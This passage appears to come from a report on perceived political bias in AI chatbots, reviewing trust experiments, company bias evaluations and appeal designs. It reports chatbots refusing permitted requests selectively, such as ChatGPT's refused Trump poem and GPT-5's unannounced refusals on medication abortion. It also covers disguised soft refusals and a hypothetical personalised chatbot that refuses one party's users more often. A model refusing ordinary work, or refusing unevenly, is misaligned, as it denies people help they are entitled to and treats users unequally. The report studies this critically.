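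Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers scored as unslanted much higher in quality than answers slanted either way. This is some evidence that people object to bias even when it favours their own side, a question the police studies left open. But someone who likes an answer may call it neutral for that reason. The neutrality instruction is better evidence, because the researchers chose which answers to change. Even so, it changed more than the balance of the answers, since a neutral answer also makes fewer firm claims for people to dislike.

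These ratings measure how people react to a piece of text, not what they believe about ChatGPT or Google. Someone convinced that Google is biased could have rated Gemini's answers as neutral without knowing they were Gemini's. Hall also reports that AI models' ratings of slant often differ from people's, so audits that rely on AI judges, such as the Princeton audit described earlier, may not reliably show what users would notice.

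### The Washington Post's test of one-sided answers

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested six newer models by sorting their answers by which side's arguments they contained. The Decoder reports the results in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
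| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social media platform, advertises its model Arya as built on conservative principles, so a company's stated politics are a poor predictor of its model's answers. OpenAI and Google are at opposite ends here, as they were in the 2025 ratings, which makes it less likely that the people who saw a slant imagined it.

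The percentages need to be read with caution. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* points out that the Post looked only at short answers, which have little room for a second side. A user might well get a more balanced picture from a longer conversation.

Presenting both sides is also an odd standard for some of the questions. One was whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, and Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour. Many conservatives would not consider leaving out that argument a sign of left-wing bias.

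### Telling people that ChatGPT is against them

People who see bias differ in other ways from those who don't, so ratings can't show how the belief itself affects people. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, addressed this by inducing the belief in randomly chosen participants. They recruited 2,144 Americans who agreed with at least one of six claims that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person then discussed one of these claims with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

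Before the conversation, each person saw one of four things:

1. a blank waiting screen
2. a general warning that AI systems may be biased, despite efforts to make them balanced
3. a message that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party
4. the same message, with facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party, and a photograph of him with one of its politicians

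People rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation.

| Seen beforehand | Average change in agreement | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | −1.20 | |
| Training data favour the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman | −0.86 | 28% |

The 28% is the difference between 1.20 and 0.86 as a share of 1.20, with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%. ChatGPT persuaded 34.4% of people who saw the blank screen to give up the claim entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest message.

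The general warning that a chatbot may be biased had no detectable effect, but people seem to react when told that it is biased against them.

Democrats and Republicans reacted to the messages in much the same way. Among people who saw the blank screen, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The partisan messages made people in both parties more likely to think so, and the difference between the parties was no longer significant. The strongest message reduced persuasion in both parties, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that it had a larger effect on strong partisans or on people who particularly distrusted the other party.

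For the other outcomes they report Cohen's d, the measure used for the roadside experiments:

d = (average with the message − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, so d gives the size of a difference relative to that variation. As before, the last column below converts d into the chance that someone who saw the strongest message would give a lower rating than someone who saw the blank screen. A chance of 50% means the message had no effect.

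| Outcome | d | Chance of a lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| How persuasive ChatGPT seemed | −0.31 | 59% |
| Support for politicians using AI to research policy | −0.24 | 57% |
| Willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again | −0.20 | 56% |
| General trust in AI chatbots | −0.10 | 53% |

The 28% loss of persuasion is only about 0.22 in the units used in this table, and the effect on general trust is less than half that. The smaller effect on trust isn't surprising, since people presumably base their trust in chatbots on many other uses, and the message concerned only one chatbot's politics.

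DiGiuseppe and Robison also had an AI model compare pairs of transcripts to see how people behaved. They thought people might put in less effort or dismiss the arguments, but found little evidence of either. People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more.

The experiment shows that believing a chatbot is biased reduces its influence, but not whether people would accept a refusal from it. People can ignore an argument they distrust and keep their opinion, but if they distrust a refusal, they still don't have what they asked for and must decide whether to try again, go elsewhere or give up. Participants who believed the chatbot was biased argued with it more, which might mean they would also fight a refusal. However, the chatbot was trying to change their minds, which invites argument.

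The messages also described slanted training data rather than unequal rules. A conservative could believe ChatGPT was trained on too much left-wing text and still think it refuses the same requests from both sides.

### Running into bias at first hand

In *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026), researchers in Hong Kong, tested how people respond to AI bias they see first-hand, with and without a warning. They recruited 437 American adults in August 2024. Some read an essay about gender bias in AI, and the rest read one about AI in general. All of them then used a mock image generator to draw people in two occupations, which they picked from a list that included surgeon and engineer. For some participants, all four pictures of each occupation showed men. The others got two men and two women for each occupation.

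People who got only pictures of men trusted AI 0.08 points less on a five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, the warning didn't change this. Guo and colleagues therefore report no direct effect of biased pictures on trust.

But the standard deviation of trust in this study was 0.82, so 0.08 points is a d of about −0.10. That is the same size as the effect on trust that DiGiuseppe and Robison found. The two studies agree much better than their conclusions suggest, and the difference lies mainly in how precisely each could measure a small effect. With the usual 5% threshold, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups needs roughly

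people per group = 15.7 / d²

For a d of 0.10, that is 1,570 people per group. Guo and colleagues had about 220 for each kind of picture.

Guo and colleagues did find that the warning's effect depended on how much the people around a participant approved of using AI. Among participants with the most approving friends and family, the all-male pictures lowered trust by 0.45 points without a warning but had no significant effect with one. This could suggest that companies should admit to bias in advance, and they recommend such disclaimers.

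The evidence for that is weak. The 0.45 is an estimate for people at the top of the approval scale. The average participant was near the middle, where the pictures made almost no difference with or without a warning. Among people whose friends and family approved least, the warning made biased pictures more damaging. The result depends on three factors at once in a sample of 437, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

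Looking for bias can make people trust a chatbot more. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair responses. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. They considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found anything wrong.

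Tolsdorf and colleagues think this happened partly because people judged trustworthiness by how useful the chatbot was. They also think people tend to treat its responses as deliberate and reasoned, even though chance plays a part in them. A user who thinks this way will assume every refusal reflects a policy, including one from the coin-flipping chatbot described at the start. If people told to look for unfairness often can't find it, those just asking for help with an email are even less likely to, so much of the belief that chatbots are biased must come from something other than noticing unfair responses.

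### Hearing about bias from others

One source of perceived bias is other people's screenshots, such as those of the Trump and Biden poems, which the news media spread further. A Brookings commentary mentions a February 2023 *Forbes* article that described the Twitter claim about the poems. It also cites a January 2023 preprint from two German universities, which concluded that ChatGPT was "left-libertarian". Someone who read both the article and the preprint would have had an anecdote and a scientific finding that seemed to confirm each other, although the anecdote was about a refusal and the finding was about slant.

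Politicians and campaigners complain of bias too. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and in July 2025 he issued an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". David Bozell, who runs the conservative Media Research Center, told Fox News that chatbots "can no longer be considered neutral and cannot be trusted". Complaints also come from the left. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention prominent Democrats who worry that AI reproduces human prejudice against some groups, and a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers, prompted by political donations from AI companies and executives.

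A claim of bias can mislead people even when it is true. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both messages were entirely true, and each made the same chatbot less persuasive to the people who read it. Anyone who wants to portray an AI company as partisan can probably find facts to support that portrayal.

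A chatbot's reputation can also change while the chatbot stays much the same. In a later study, Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed significantly in response to the new politics in Washington.

Companies sometimes confirm suspicions that their chatbots are biased. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong race or gender. After a public outcry, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged that the responses were biased, as Guo and colleagues recount. In the same month, when asked whether Hitler or Musk's internet memes had done more harm to society, Gemini did not choose either. Google quickly fixed that response.

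The pictures were in one way more damaging than the missing Trump poem, because anybody who knows what a historical figure looked like can see that a picture is wrong. A refusal to write about Trump looks uneven only when compared with a poem about Biden, and a sceptic can suspect that the pair is a fluke. Pichai's admission also removed any doubt that the system was at fault, whereas OpenAI's researchers could not say for certain why ChatGPT had refused.

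About a year later, Americans in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study rated the text of Google's models as the most neutral. They didn't know that it was Google's, so the ratings don't show whether the company's reputation had recovered. But people can find a model's answers neutral even when its maker has had a reputation for bias.

A chatbot's nationality may also affect how biased it seems. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) describes an experiment in China that tests whether hostile media perception extends to chatbots that correct climate misinformation with a geopolitical angle. The experiment varies whether the AI is foreign or domestic and whether the correction includes evidence. This design can test the effect of a chatbot's label, which studies with anonymous answers do not measure.

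### Trust on the left and on the right

In the UK, people on the right trust chatbots slightly more than others do, whereas they should trust them less if a belief in left-wing bias seriously damaged trust. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and asked each about two of six topics. For information about elections, 63% trusted chatbots at least somewhat. That was lower than the share who trusted experts, search engines, or friends and family, but higher than the share who trusted newspapers or television.

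Participants placed themselves on a political scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). For each 10 points further right, the odds of trusting chatbots about elections were roughly 11% higher. If 63% of people at the midpoint trust them, for example, this implies that about 69% of people at 75 do, and 57% of people at 25. Enock and Margetts report a similar pattern for legal matters and personal relationships, but not for climate change, health or public services.

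This doesn't show that perceived bias is harmless, because the survey asked about trust in accuracy, not about bias, and British conservatives may not share American conservatives' suspicions. People on the right were also a little more positive about chatbots in general, so they might trust them even more if they thought them neutral. How often people used chatbots mattered far more than their politics. Regular users had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform, and 93% had tried a chatbot, a higher share than in other UK surveys.

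Americans may not have made up their minds about whether chatbots are politically biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that most people who saw the blank screen, in December 2025 and early January 2026, had no strong opinion on the question. If opinion is still unsettled, politicians and the press could still do much to influence it.

### Questions that miss unequal treatment

Researchers rarely measure perceived bias well. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 15 studies of bias. Only two of the studies defined their terms, and none used a validated measure of how users experience bias. A validated measure is a set of questions that researchers have checked, for example by confirming that people answer consistently and that the questions don't just pick up a related feeling such as distrust.

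Amat-Lefort and colleagues therefore wrote and tested their own questions, and put them to 1,343 people in seven countries who use chatbots for emotional support. The questions covered matters such as whether the chatbot makes prejudiced assumptions about the user's culture, gender or sexual orientation. In standard deviations, the links were:

- perceived bias → trust: −0.11
- perceived bias → perceived benefits: −0.30
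- trust → use: 0.35
- perceived benefits → use: 0.48

Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives −0.11 × 0.35 ≈ −0.04 through trust and −0.30 × 0.48 ≈ −0.14 through benefits. Nearly four-fifths of the link between perceived bias and lower use runs through people's sense that the chatbot helps them less. A user who thinks a chatbot misjudges people like them may stop using it because they find its advice unhelpful, without considering whether it is fair. In the regional comparison, the link between perceived bias and trust was significant only in Italy and Spain.

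These are associations from a single survey. The analysis included only current users, so it left out anyone who had given up on chatbots because of bias.

Even a well-tested scale of this kind does not measure the belief that matters most for refusals, that the chatbot would have answered somebody else. DiGiuseppe and Robison's check has the same limitation. They asked people whether ChatGPT had a left-wing or right-wing bias, and a person could answer "relatively neutral" while believing that it refuses one side's jokes and writes the other's. The statement in the Twitter survey that the company "treats everyone the same" comes much closer to measuring this belief, but it was only one survey item.

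### Unequal refusals remain untested

No experiment seems to have shown people a chatbot that refuses one group and answers another, then measured whether they accept the refusal. Studies of perceived bias measure slant, trust or persuasion, and the audits and refusal experiments described earlier do not answer this question either.

In the basic comparison, everyone would get the same refusal, and some would then learn that a member of the other party got an answer. A third group, who would be refused and then learn that a member of their *own* party got an answer, is just as important. They would also know that the chatbot is inconsistent and could have done the task, but they would have no reason to think it had taken sides. If people retried more often when the other party got the answer, the apparent favouritism would be to blame, whereas equal retry rates in the two groups told about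 someone else's answer would mean that the inconsistency bothers people.

Such an experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group, roughly twice as many as DiGiuseppe and Robison had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in retrying from 20% to 25%.

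## Design choices meant to make moderation fairer in users' eyes

AI companies publish their rules and test results, collect complaints and adapt chatbots to individual users, partly so that people will see refusals as fair. Some of these choices make people feel better informed or heard. There is much less evidence that any of them persuades people that a system treats everyone alike.

### Published rules

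Since 2024, OpenAI has published the *Model Spec*, a document describing how its models should behave. The version dated 27 October 2025 gives each rule a level of authority that determines who can override it. The rules most relevant to even-handedness are spread across three of the five levels.

| Level | What can override it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing | Apply the same standards in similar situations, whatever someone's demographic group |
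| User | An explicit instruction from the user or from a developer who builds on the model | Take an objective point of view, but argue for any side on request |
| Guideline | Context alone, such as the user's history | Never avoid a topic solely because it is controversial |

The document illustrates the root rule with a geometry proof, which must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. In other examples, it is a violation to refuse when a user asks for an argument that buildings should be limited to three storeys, or even that Stalin was a good leader. By these standards, ChatGPT's refusal to write the Trump poem in 2023 would be a mistake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", which users had no way of telling in 2023.

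The Model Spec also covers how to refuse. In one example, when a user asks why ChatGPT won't help write erotica, the approved response says that OpenAI's policies prohibit it and offers help with the parts of the story that are allowed. The Model Spec treats both a bare "I can't help with that" and a lecture on the reasons for restricting such material as violations. OpenAI therefore prefers refusals that cite policy, which Li, Wang and colleagues found to be rare in practice. As an exception, the model may answer as if it didn't know when even a refusal would confirm dangerous or confidential information, though OpenAI expects this to be extremely rare.

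The latest update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, dated 18 August 2026, deals mainly with teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits. None of the listed changes concerns political balance.

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude that moves away from a simple list of rules (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that fixed rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic keeps fixed rules for a few extreme cases, such as help with biological weapons, and otherwise wants Claude to use judgement.

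*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude should be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". The word "rightly" means that an unearned good reputation would not meet this standard. A passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to withhold its reasons for refusing but requires it to be open about not helping. This rules out disguised partial answers, the type of refusal that participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment liked best, but permits refusals without a reason, the type they liked least.

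Users who know a rule can check a refusal against it, but judgement is harder to check. When a model using judgement responds differently to two similar requests, users may not be able to tell whether some difference between the requests justifies it. However, Pattison and colleagues found that a model that follows rules too closely can end up defending bad ones.

Neither document guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude might not always live up to its ideals. OpenAI also says that published rules constrain change, because any change has to be explicit. This is true of the text, but a retrained model can behave differently without any change to the text. GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion in September 2025, and Dai and colleagues found no announcement of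 the change.

Most users will probably never read either document. Even among the Twitter rule-breakers surveyed, a quarter were unaware or unsure that Twitter had rules on behaviour. The constitution is also hard for the public to read, because Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility.

Showing users a company's rules may make its moderation seem more transparent. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) had 2,936 Americans report an offensive post through one of 54 versions of a mock reporting form, some of which displayed the platform's rules with examples. Those who saw the rules with examples rated the process as more transparent than those who saw no rules (5.44 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale). The two groups were about equally confident that the platform would review reports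 consistently whoever sent them (5.59 against 5.51, a difference that chance could easily produce).

### Published tests of even-handedness

On 9 October 2025 OpenAI published a test of its own models. As OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains, the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each running from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each response from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

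- dismissing the user's political view
- echoing and amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side of a question that has several
- refusing a political request without a reason that is valid under the Model Spec

Older models scored up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, and the models rarely refused to answer.

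This is weak evidence about selective refusal. The five versions of a question differ in more than political slant, so the responses could differ for other reasons. On immigration, for example, the mildly liberal version asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. The grader also scored one response at a time, which Kashif and colleagues showed is a poor way to detect unevenness. And because OpenAI counts only refusals that its own rules don't justify, the score wouldn't reflect a slant in the rules themselves.

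OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, 1% of them were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. In The Washington Post's test, described earlier, 80% of the later GPT-5.5's short answers to political questions gave only left-leaning arguments. The two figures come from different models and questions, so they don't contradict each other outright. But OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias, so a user who reads both figures has reason to wonder how strict OpenAI's grader is.

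Anthropic's test, published on 13 November 2025, comes closer to a true paired-prompt test. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that the law weakens it. The test measures whether the two responses are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. It counts refusals separately so that a model can't seem even-handed merely by refusing both prompts.

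The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness at 97%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. A score of 94% leaves about 81 uneven pairs out of 1,350. The percentage doesn't show whether those pairs were split between the two sides or all favoured one, which is what users who suspect a chatbot of taking sides would most want to know.

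The scoring can also exaggerate small differences. Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, the code it released with the test, converts the grader's estimated probability that a pair is even-handed into a yes or no, with a cut-off of 0.5. A model would score 100% if every pair got 0.55, but 0% if every pair got 0.45.

A model can also score high and still be slanted. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against the Affordable Care Act but lean left whenever someone asks for its own view. Plushcap adds in a summary of the study that the test covers only American politics and single exchanges, so it would not detect a chatbot that becomes one-sided in a longer conversation.

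In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a broader set of tests that checks its models against as many statements in the Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. These tests can show whether a model generally follows the rules on political balance, but they have too few examples per statement to measure a small gap between groups.

### When companies grade themselves

One objection to both tests is that the company chose the questions, defined bias and used its own model as the judge. That model may have the same biases as the models it grades. If the training text led both to treat one side's vocabulary as neutral, the judge would not mark that vocabulary as biased.

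The companies have replies. OpenAI checked its grader on reference responses it had written to illustrate objectivity. Even these didn't get a perfect score of zero, which suggests that the grader was at least not lenient towards OpenAI's own idea of a good answer. Anthropic published its test so that critics can rerun it with a different judge or different questions. Anthropic's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also rated a Google model above itself.

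Anthropic then had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade responses to 250 of the prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges' even-handedness results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Soft refusals look like this, so a test that relied on GPT-5 could miss the refusals that users also find hardest to notice.

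A rival company's model is a better check than none, but Hall found that AI ratings of slant often differ from people's. A stronger check would be to have Republicans and Democrats, whose trust is at stake, rate the paired responses without knowing which model wrote them. Who does the rating matters a good deal because, as Anthropic concedes in a line quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

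Publishing a score also gives a company a reason to train for it. OpenAI says it built its test to evaluate and train its models. Such training may make models fairer, but it also makes the score a less reliable guide to how they treat requests outside the test. Neither company's test measured whether scores affect users' trust.

### Government demands for neutrality

The July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" applies to the language models US federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they shouldn't favour. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts and to give users a way to report biased responses. The order doesn't regulate the chatbots the public uses, but companies that serve both agencies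 and the public often build both products on the same model.

The company tests followed the order within four months. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic presented its work while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder thinks the tests are likely a response to the order, though Anthropic doesn't say so. The order can't be the only cause, since OpenAI told its reviewers in 2023 not to favour any political group, and its February 2025 announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, tells models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda.

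Supporters can argue that such rules restore confidence in two ways. Many conservatives have believed since 2023 that chatbots treat them unfairly, and a large customer that insists on neutrality gives companies a reason to look for the problem and publish what they find. A demand from an elected government also partly answers Abiri's complaint that nobody authorised AI companies to set the rules.

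The opposing argument is that neutrality looks partisan when one side demands it. "Woke" is one side's insult for the other, and the order comes from a president who is the subject of many of the disputed requests. If Claude now gives a conservative argument more space, a Democrat who found the earlier answers balanced may see the change as a concession to the White House. The Decoder's headline that Anthropic wants to avoid the "woke AI" label encourages that reading.

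The second argument is plausible because DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT persuades people less once they hear that it favours the other party. News that a company had changed its chatbot to satisfy a Republican president could have a similar effect on Democrats, though it might also reassure Republicans. Researchers could test how much of the reaction depends on who made the demand by showing people identical answers and telling some that the company chose the neutrality policy and others that the government required it.

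### Appeals and the chance to object

Experiments on moderation and automated decisions give only partial support to the idea that having a say makes an unwelcome decision seem fairer.

In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several ways for social media users to appeal against a moderation decision. None made the decision seem fairer, or the system more accountable or trustworthy, than having no appeal. The written appeals help explain why, as users objected not only to the decision but also to the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. Reversing a single decision on appeal can't show users that others get the same treatment.

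Shim and Jhaver's experiment separates these beliefs more clearly. Half of the participants got a text box to explain what was wrong with the post they were reporting. Participants then rated three statements from 1 to 7.

| Belief | No text box | Text box |
|---|---|---|
| I can fully express my objections | 4.94 | 5.67 |
| I can see enough of how the review works | 5.27 | 5.33 |
| The review will be consistent whoever reports the post | 5.54 | 5.55 |

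The first difference is about half a standard deviation, which is large for a change so easy to make. The other two could be due to chance. Telling people that a bot would review the report, instead of a human or an unnamed moderator, didn't make them expect more consistency either (5.55 against 5.54).

The one apparent effect of design on expected consistency is probably noise. People who chose from a short list of rule violations rated expected consistency at 5.61, and those who also had to pick a subcategory rated it at 5.48. Shim and Jhaver report a p-value of 0.01 for this comparison, but their test statistic of 1.91 implies about 0.03 for a one-tailed test or 0.06 for a two-tailed test. They had also predicted the opposite direction, and a test of all three versions together found no significant difference.

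The participants were reporting somebody else's post on an imaginary platform, and they never learned what happened to their report. Their belief that enforcement was consistent started high, at around 5.5 out of 7, whereas most of Twitter's rule-breakers already thought it was uneven. A text box might do more for people who begin with a grievance, or it might only annoy them. In this study, the text box made no significant difference to whether participants expected to report posts in future, and it made reporting feel slightly more demanding.

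More encouraging evidence comes from a study of an AI system that decides on loan applications (Chuan, Sun and Tian, 2025, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). Explaining its decisions with a decision tree, a diagram of the yes-or-no tests that lead to a result, made the procedure seem fairer even to people whose applications it denied. Letting them appeal also made it seem fairer.

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, found no such benefit from information. They told 929 people in Germany that an AI would allocate work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places among a group. Each person got their preferred option in two of the four cases. One third learned nothing about the method, one third read a short summary of the factors the AI used, and one third saw a technical description with a diagram of a neural network.

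Getting the preferred option greatly improved ratings of fairness, trust and acceptance, but the explanations made no difference. Esch and colleagues calculated Bayes factors and found that, for all five outcomes, the data were at least 300 times as likely if the explanations had no effect as if they had one. The data were also more than 75 times as likely if the explanations helped losers no more than winners as if they helped losers more. This conflicts with the pattern Brockner and Wiesenfeld described, in which procedure matters most to people who get a bad result.

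The details of the experiment make the conflict less serious. Participants read about the method before they learned the result, so nobody got a reason for a particular refusal, which a decision tree can provide. Each participant also experienced both good and bad outcomes but only one level of explanation, so they could easily compare outcomes but not explanations. Losing meant getting a different garden plot or task, which is less insulting than being told that a request was inappropriate.

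These four experiments give a chatbot company more reason to explain a specific refusal than to describe its system in general, and little reason to expect that an appeal button will persuade users that its rules are even-handed. All four relied on what people said, so they can't show whether anyone would have stopped trying to get around a refusal.

### Which chatbots let users contest a refusal

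Users of ChatGPT and Claude can give a response a thumbs-down, but they don't hear about any decision that follows. They can also appeal the loss of their account, but no major chatbot appears to let users send a single refusal to a person for review and get an answer.

Users can argue with the chatbot itself and supply missing facts, for instance by explaining that a question about drug doses is for a nursing course, but OpenAI does not want the model to drop a rule because a user argues that the rule is wrong. In the erotica example, the Model Spec classes it as a violation when the model decides that the user has "made a really good case" and drops the policy.

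This limit frustrates users who want a say, but it protects equal treatment. If a good argument could change the rule, articulate and persistent people would get more from the chatbot than others who made the same request. The chatbot also can't check the facts users give it, so a confident liar may do better than an honest user who explains badly. Lawyers can reduce such differences in court, but most chatbot users have to rely on their own skill at writing prompts.

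OpenAI lets the public comment on its rules as a whole. It gathered views from about 1,000 people in pilot studies before the February 2025 version of the rules, and in September 2025 it made several changes based on public input through a process it calls Collective Alignment. This gives people a voice without letting anyone bargain for an exception. But other people's comments on the policy may not make a user feel heard when their own request has just been refused.

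### Adapting to each user

A chatbot that remembers its users can avoid many unwelcome refusals by learning what each person wants. But this can also lead it to refuse one user what it gives another.

Take an invented chatbot that writes jokes about the two main American parties. Under a uniform rule, it refuses 30% of these requests whoever makes them. Its makers then let it adapt. It now refuses 10% of requests for jokes about the *other* party and 50% of requests for jokes about the user's *own* party, which it has learned that people tend to dislike. If nine in ten of each user's requests are for jokes about the other party, the refusal rate becomes

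0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%

A Republican who asks for a joke about Democrats now gets a refusal 10% of the time, while a Democrat who types the same words gets one 50% of the time. A simple audit would miss this difference because the two groups' refusal totals are identical. Users in both groups would probably report being satisfied with the change in a survey, since they get less than half as many refusals as before. They would discover the difference only if two of them compared their screens.

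The company might reply that it follows one rule for everyone, which is to respect each user's sensitivities. That is a good defence of varying tone or length, since nobody is wronged when a chatbot gives brief answers to people who like them. It is a weaker defence of varying refusals, because a Democrat who wants a joke about Democrats is denied it on the basis of an assumption about Democrats.

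OpenAI's Model Spec bars personalisation from overriding anything above the guideline level, so it can't change the root rule on fairness or, unless the user explicitly asks, the default of objectivity. In its 2026 post, OpenAI says that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who asks for a conservative point of view knows why the answers lean that way, but if the chatbot infers that preference from old conversations, the user may mistake the slant for fact.

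The rule against avoiding controversial topics is easier to override because it is only a guideline. A user's history can override it without anyone asking, although a more general passage forbids steering users by refusing to engage with such topics. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory measured slant, so it can't show whether memory also changes what ChatGPT refuses.

OpenAI deliberately treats some users differently. It applies extra restrictions to people under 18, which most adults would accept. It also lets developers who build apps on its models choose a political stance, and the Model Spec gives the example of an app whose chatbot always opposes affirmative action. Users of such an app may not know about the instruction and could blame the underlying model for the bias. OpenAI promises not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself.

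### One box that could do either

Shim and Jhaver's results suggest that users would feel more able to express themselves if a company put a text box under every refusal and invited them to say why it was wrong. Their participants felt that way even though the platform was a mock-up and no moderator was going to review anything. A company could therefore look more willing to listen without reading the messages, which is the danger MacCoun raised about fair procedures in general.

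The box where users complain about refusals could also make those refusals fairer. The company could run a paired-prompt test on each contested request, and engineers could correct any gap in treatment that a difference in risk didn't explain. The user who complained would see the same box and thank-you message whether or not the company did this.

However, fixing only the refusals that users contest can make a chatbot less even-handed, because some groups complain more than others. Suppose a chatbot has 80 selective refusals, 40 against each political side, and one side contests 80% of the refusals that hurt it while the other contests 20%. If the company fixes every contested refusal, it removes 32 against the first side and 8 against the second. The chatbot was balanced overall, but it now has 8 selective refusals against the side that complains more and 32 against the side that complains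 less.

The company could avoid this by letting complaints decide which topics to examine and then testing requests from both sides on each topic, regardless of who complained. It could also publish the gap in refusals between the two sides before and after the corrections, so outsiders could repeat the test. The gap would stay the same if the box were only for show.
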